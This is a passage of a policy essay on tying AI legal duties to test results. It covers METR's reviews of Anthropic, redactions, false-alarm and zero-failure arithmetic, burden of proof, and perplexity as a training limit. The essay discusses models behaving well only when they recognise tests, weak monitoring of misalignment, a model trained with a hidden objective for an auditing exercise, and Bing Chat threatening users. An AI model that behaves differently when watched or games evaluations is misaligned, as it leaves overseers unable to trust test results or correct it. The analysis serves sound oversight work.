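*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how Anthropic's terms have worked in practice. METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

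That is still better than the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims under an older agreement that allowed the company to block the whole review, although the company removed nothing.

In a 2025 review for OpenAI, METR had compared a published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company responded to its advice. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. The deletion didn't change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence about whether its advice had made a difference.

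Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a training method that a rival could copy. But when a company removes the evidence from an evaluator's report, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

Gyges (2026) questions METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only the authority that the company can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

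METR reduces its financial conflicts of interest by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Social ties are harder to avoid in a field of a few hundred specialists, and an evaluator with no ties to the industry might not know enough to find problems. Financial auditors disclose such ties and keep anyone with a close relationship off the audit. METR could do the same for the staff it sends to Anthropic, but not for the organisation as a whole.

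Gyges's point about authority is the strongest, because METR can't make Anthropic keep giving it access after a damaging report. A statute could give accredited evaluators a right of access and require a developer that ends an arrangement early to explain why to the regulator. It could also let CAISI or a new audit board check the redactions. Transluce's full findings will go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under review.

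## Linking legal duties to test results

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but American law hardly specifies what must happen if they find a dangerous model. CAISI can test a model but can't act on the result, while Lutnick's June order used legal authority without an agreed test. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by designing each rule together with the test it relies on. The requirements for the test depend on the policy lever.

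| Lever | What it needs from safety science | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A threshold that companies can check in advance and regulators can verify | The law covers the wrong models, or companies decide for themselves that they are exempt |
| Lawsuit | A standard of care: which tests a careful developer would run, and how often they give wrong answers | Courts fall back on whatever the industry already does |
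| Treaty | A verification method that rivals both trust | Each side suspects the other of cheating |
| Emergency order | A result that shows serious danger, and a retest that would justify lifting the order | Nobody can tell whether the order was right or when it should end |

Companies can easily avoid a legal duty if nobody else can measure whether they meet the threshold for it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. Researchers checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites this law as a warning and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify.

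### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence for the risks behind them meets a high standard. They wanted researchers to map the ways AI can do harm, measure how much danger it adds to that of existing technology, and work out beforehand which policies would suit which conditions. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. The best reason to wait is that a bad rule is hard to remove. If a legislature had based a law entirely on training compute in 2023, that law would now rely on an increasingly poor measure of danger.

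Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the existing evidence is biased because companies hold most of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Tobacco and oil companies also spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

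Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt a reporting duty now, even though it can also be a reason to postpone a ban. They list 15 process duties, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting shutdown procedures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one, a government testing institute. Nobody had adopted their proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which would help judges set a standard of care.

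The California report takes a similar approach, which it calls evidence-generating policy. It recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incident reporting that starts with a narrow set of harms and expands as agencies learn. It also recommends that regulators be able to change a threshold's value or replace the measure it uses. Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers, so wanting evidence first is closer to wanting rules that produce it than it seems.

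All three positions are compatible with reporting duties, but they differ most over bans and powers to block a release. Casper and colleagues also slightly understate the burden of process rules. Registering a model is cheap, but they count independent risk assessments as process rules too, and these can cost over $1 million each and need experts who are already scarce. A process rule can also become a substantive one, because a company that must pass an audit before release can't release a model that fails.

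The California approach seems the best way to start, but a company could file honest reports for years without anyone acting on them. A legislature can prevent this by deciding which test results will trigger which duties before anyone knows whose model will fail.

### What tests can and cannot establish

Tests can prove that a model is able to do something, as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on AISI's hardest practice network did, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is unable to do something.

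Ability is also different from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's success on a test is weak evidence of when it would attempt the same task on its own. A power to block models therefore requires separate evidence about a model's abilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and its safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. Tests may cover too few tasks, the questions may have leaked into the training data, or customers may give the model tools it didn't have during testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between question formats. If the law set a pass mark of 90%, a model could pass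 with 95% on multiple-choice questions and fail with 80% when it had to write its own answers. A statute that requires "safety testing" without specifying the format lets the developer pick the easier one.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use, most reliably on tests that look least like real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

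Even full disclosure of a frontier model's weights and training records may not reveal how it will behave outside a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and a statistician could check it if its owner disclosed the trade secret.

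### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August report argued that misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developer didn't intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its reasons were that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment would probably have shown up, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, missing from the public version, suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

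This is a reassuring conclusion with a short life, because it doesn't carry over to a more capable successor.

METR reached a similarly mixed result on automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up AI development more than people can manage. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

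After that November finding, the law could reasonably require more frequent reports or stricter security, for example. The finding would be a poor basis for banning the models, since METR thought the risk was low. But a warning threshold is of little use if nothing follows when a model may have crossed it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the test will flag 4 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones, or 13.5 in total, and will miss 1 dangerous model.

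| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Cleared | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

About 30% of the flagged models are dangerous (4 ÷ 13.5), even though the test looks fairly accurate. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, but not to ban it permanently. The percentage depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only 1 in 100 models were dangerous, fewer than 8% of the flagged models would be.

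A second test of the flagged models would help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 3.2 of the 4 dangerous models and about 1 of the 9.5 safe ones, so about 77% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the two tests together would miss 1.8 dangerous models instead of 1. And if a model passes the second test because it recognises that test too, the extra test increases confidence without improving safety.

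A short hold can be worthwhile despite the false alarms. At the earlier figure of $100 million per model for a month's delay, holding all 13.5 models would cost $1.35 billion. If the extra month let developers find and fix the four dangerous ones, the hold would pay for itself as long as each fix prevented about $340 million of expected harm. A permanent ban would need far stronger evidence, because each mistaken ban would forfeit the whole value of a safe product.

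### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model help with a weapon, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

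A 1% failure rate would be a problem for a widely used product. A million dangerous requests would produce 10,000 harmful answers, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the model recognised 90% of the 300 trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The failure rate could then be nearly 10%, and the testers would probably not know which 30 they were.

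Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to show how a clean record can mislead. Engineers took comfort from its nine successful flights before it broke apart on the tenth. By the same arithmetic, nine successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

### Who should have to prove what?

Because these tests are so uncertain, many decisions will depend on who has the burden of proof. Developers have it if they need approval to release a model, while the government normally has it if releases are allowed unless the government blocks them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the Commerce Secretary to justify an emergency order at a hearing.

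The table above shows how either rule can fail. Suppose the government may block a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the government can't block any of them, and all five dangerous models reach the market. Now suppose the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1%. Even a model that passes the test has a 1.2% chance (1 ÷ 86.5), so nobody can release anything. A legislature that sets a standard of proof without knowing the tests' error rates could create a power that officials can never use, or could ban all releases by accident.

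With METR's October findings, the result would also depend on who had the burden of proof. The government would probably lose if it had to prove danger, because METR thought the risk was low, but Anthropic would lose if it had to rule out misalignment, because METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for that.

Who bears the burden of proof should probably depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the release can reasonably go ahead unless the government has grounds for a hold. Fairly modest grounds, such as one failed test, could justify a hold of only a few weeks. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and the effects of using a powerful model to build its successor may be just as hard to reverse. Before either step, the developer should have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,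 that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also makes sense to put the burden on the developer because it knows the most about the model and can produce the evidence most easily.

Some developers now accept a version of this. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman under which companies would agree on limits and would need adequate safeguards before each step up. They did not propose an outside verifier or government overseer, so developers would judge their own evidence.

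### Perplexity as a yardstick

The yardstick for these limits came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

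L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (2.1). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more surprising abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. He also expects that, in that range, existing methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will become better at noticing tests.

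Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to monitor models reached a specific milestone. One example would be developing a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Perplexity has advantages over compute. If a company learns to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, its compute total falls but the model's perplexity doesn't get worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a comment, which he attributes to METR, that perplexity is a much better direction than compute alone because so much progress comes from efficiency.

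But the number is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.76 per token, for a total of 760. A rival's model predicts the same file equally well but splits it into 1,200 tokens. Its loss per token is 760 ÷ 1,200, or 0.63, so it appears to be well past a limit of 0.68 even though it is no better than the first model.

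Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. The companies would also need to use the same text, since some code is easier to predict than other code. A public testing office could keep a secret collection of new code and run it through each company's model. It would have to replace the collection regularly and leave out code that any company's models had helped to write, because that company's later models would predict it unusually well.

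Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that the two companies' scales weren't comparable. His more serious objection was that perplexity doesn't measure what happens after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. If a treaty or statute capped only the loss, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief reports. He also raised the idea of checks by evaluators working inside the companies.

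Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but much weaker against using it to decide which models need closer testing. Pachocki himself wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. The California report suggests comparing possible thresholds by when a company can know the result, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

| Yardstick | When a company knows it | Can outsiders check it? | Main gap |
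|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Yes, with chip and power records | More efficient training |
| Perplexity | During pre-training | Yes, with a shared text and access to the model | Reinforcement learning and tools |
| Capability tests | After training, or at checkpoints | Yes, with enough access and skill | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Harm in use | After release | Partly, through incident reports | Too late for irreversible harm |

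A sensible law would use all four in turn. Regulators can use compute to decide who has to register, perplexity to get early warning that a model is unusually capable, and capability tests to decide on safeguards. Incident reports then show what the tests missed.

### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

In drug law, Congress has tried both ways of allocating the burden. After a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for approval and to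 prove that their drugs worked.

When a 1962 US law required drug makers to prove that their products worked, researchers already had a good method for doing so, the randomised controlled trial. The law gave companies a reason to run far more of these trials. It also led the FDA to re-examine drugs it had let through since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 older products ineffective. AI developers have no method as dependable as a randomised trial for showing that a model won't misbehave, so a similar approval rule today would require proof that may not exist. But regulators should copy the re-examination by applying better tests, when they arrive, to models people are already using.

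A drug is also the same molecule after approval, whereas developers change their models often and customers connect them to new tools. The FDA's rules for AI in medical devices are a closer comparison. A manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance, and the FDA can order recalls. The FDA had authorised over 1,250 such devices by early 2025, but Rost notes that none used generative AI and most were narrow systems whose performance reviewers could still judge. Monitoring after approval is weak even for these devices. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), only 9% of the AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for it.

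Aviation engineers manage risks too small to measure directly. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, work out how they can fail together and add backups. This works because they understand how an aircraft functions. Researchers understand far less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour, which is a good reason to fund that research alongside better tests.

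The Boeing 737 MAX shows how linking legal duties to test results can fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if a new flight-control system malfunctioned, and the regulator accepted this. In the two crashes that followed, pilots faced several alarms at once, and 346 people died. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, before investigators had established the cause. The American regulator later specified the repairs and training it required, checked them with test flights, and let the aircraft return to service after 20 months. Regulators could similarly issue an emergency order for an AI model on incomplete evidence and lift it once the model passed a definite test.

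Aviation also has a good way to learn about problems before they cause deaths. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator often waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. The California report recommends similar incentives for AI, because organisations often fail to report incidents even when the law requires them to.

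### The case against linking rules to tests

Some objections to linking legal duties to test results are strong. Developers will train their models to pass any test with legal consequences. Keeping the questions secret and changing them often reduces this problem but also makes it harder for a company to challenge a bad result. Developers may also share less with testers if a worrying result could delay a launch.

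The most serious objection to linking legal duties to test results is that it can reward bad science. If strict duties begin only when a test becomes accurate enough, a company that dislikes those duties has a reason to keep the test from improving. It could withhold access, dispute every method and call for more research, as Casper and colleagues fear. The answer is to set a date after which the lack of a good test counts against the developer, at least for irreversible steps.

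Linking legal duties to test results also won't help, however well the law is enforced, if models become so good at recognising evaluations that passing is no evidence of safety. The legislature would then have to choose between accepting an unknown risk and limiting development by a cruder measure, such as compute. It should make that choice before the tests fail, because companies with a finished model will push hard for accepting the risk.

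### A sequence for a legislature

A single statute could contain all the following steps, so that later ones wouldn't need a new vote.

1. **Start with duties that don't need good tests.** Developers register large training runs, report incidents and give the public testing office access to their models. The law also protects outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid this work, and more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for such protection in 2024.
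2. **Measure the tests.** Within a year, the testing office publishes the error rates of each test it uses. It can estimate them by planting known faults in models and asking independent teams to look for them. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model trained to have a hidden objective. Three of four teams found it, and the fourth had no access to the weights or training data.
3. **Allow short holds.** If a model fails a published test, officials can delay its release for up to 30 days while someone else repeats the test. They must give written reasons and say what result would end the hold.
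4. **Tighten the rule when a test is good enough.** The statute could require a test to catch at least 90% of planted dangers and wrongly flag no more than 5% of safe models. A model that failed such a test, and then a separate confirming one, would stay off the market until its developer fixed it. The confirming test matters because, with 5 dangerous models in 100, only about half the models flagged by the first test would be dangerous.
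5. **Set a date for irreversible steps.** After three years, say, a developer that wants to publish the weights of a very capable model must make a safety case, even if nobody has a test that meets the standard.
6. **Review the whole arrangement twice a year.** The testing office retires tests that nearly every model passes or that models can recognise, and retests models already in use when it has something better. Xavier similarly recommends reviews every three or six months and if-then triggers that take effect automatically.

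The numbers are illustrative. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, so the testing office should treat a 90% detection rate as a best case.

The tests behind a rule are probably not good enough to support it if competent evaluators reach opposite conclusions about the same model, or if officials keep granting exceptions because nobody can comply. An agency lifting an order without repeating the test that led to it is also a bad sign. In each case the agency should fall back on holds and reporting until the tests improve.

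The signs that testing has no consequences are easy to miss because the testing itself continues. Launches are never delayed, whatever the evaluators find, and the same weakness appears in one report after another. Developers may also change a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be improvements, since early thresholds were often vague. But a regulator should ask the company to report its results under both the old and new thresholds, and to explain any case where a model crosses only the old one.
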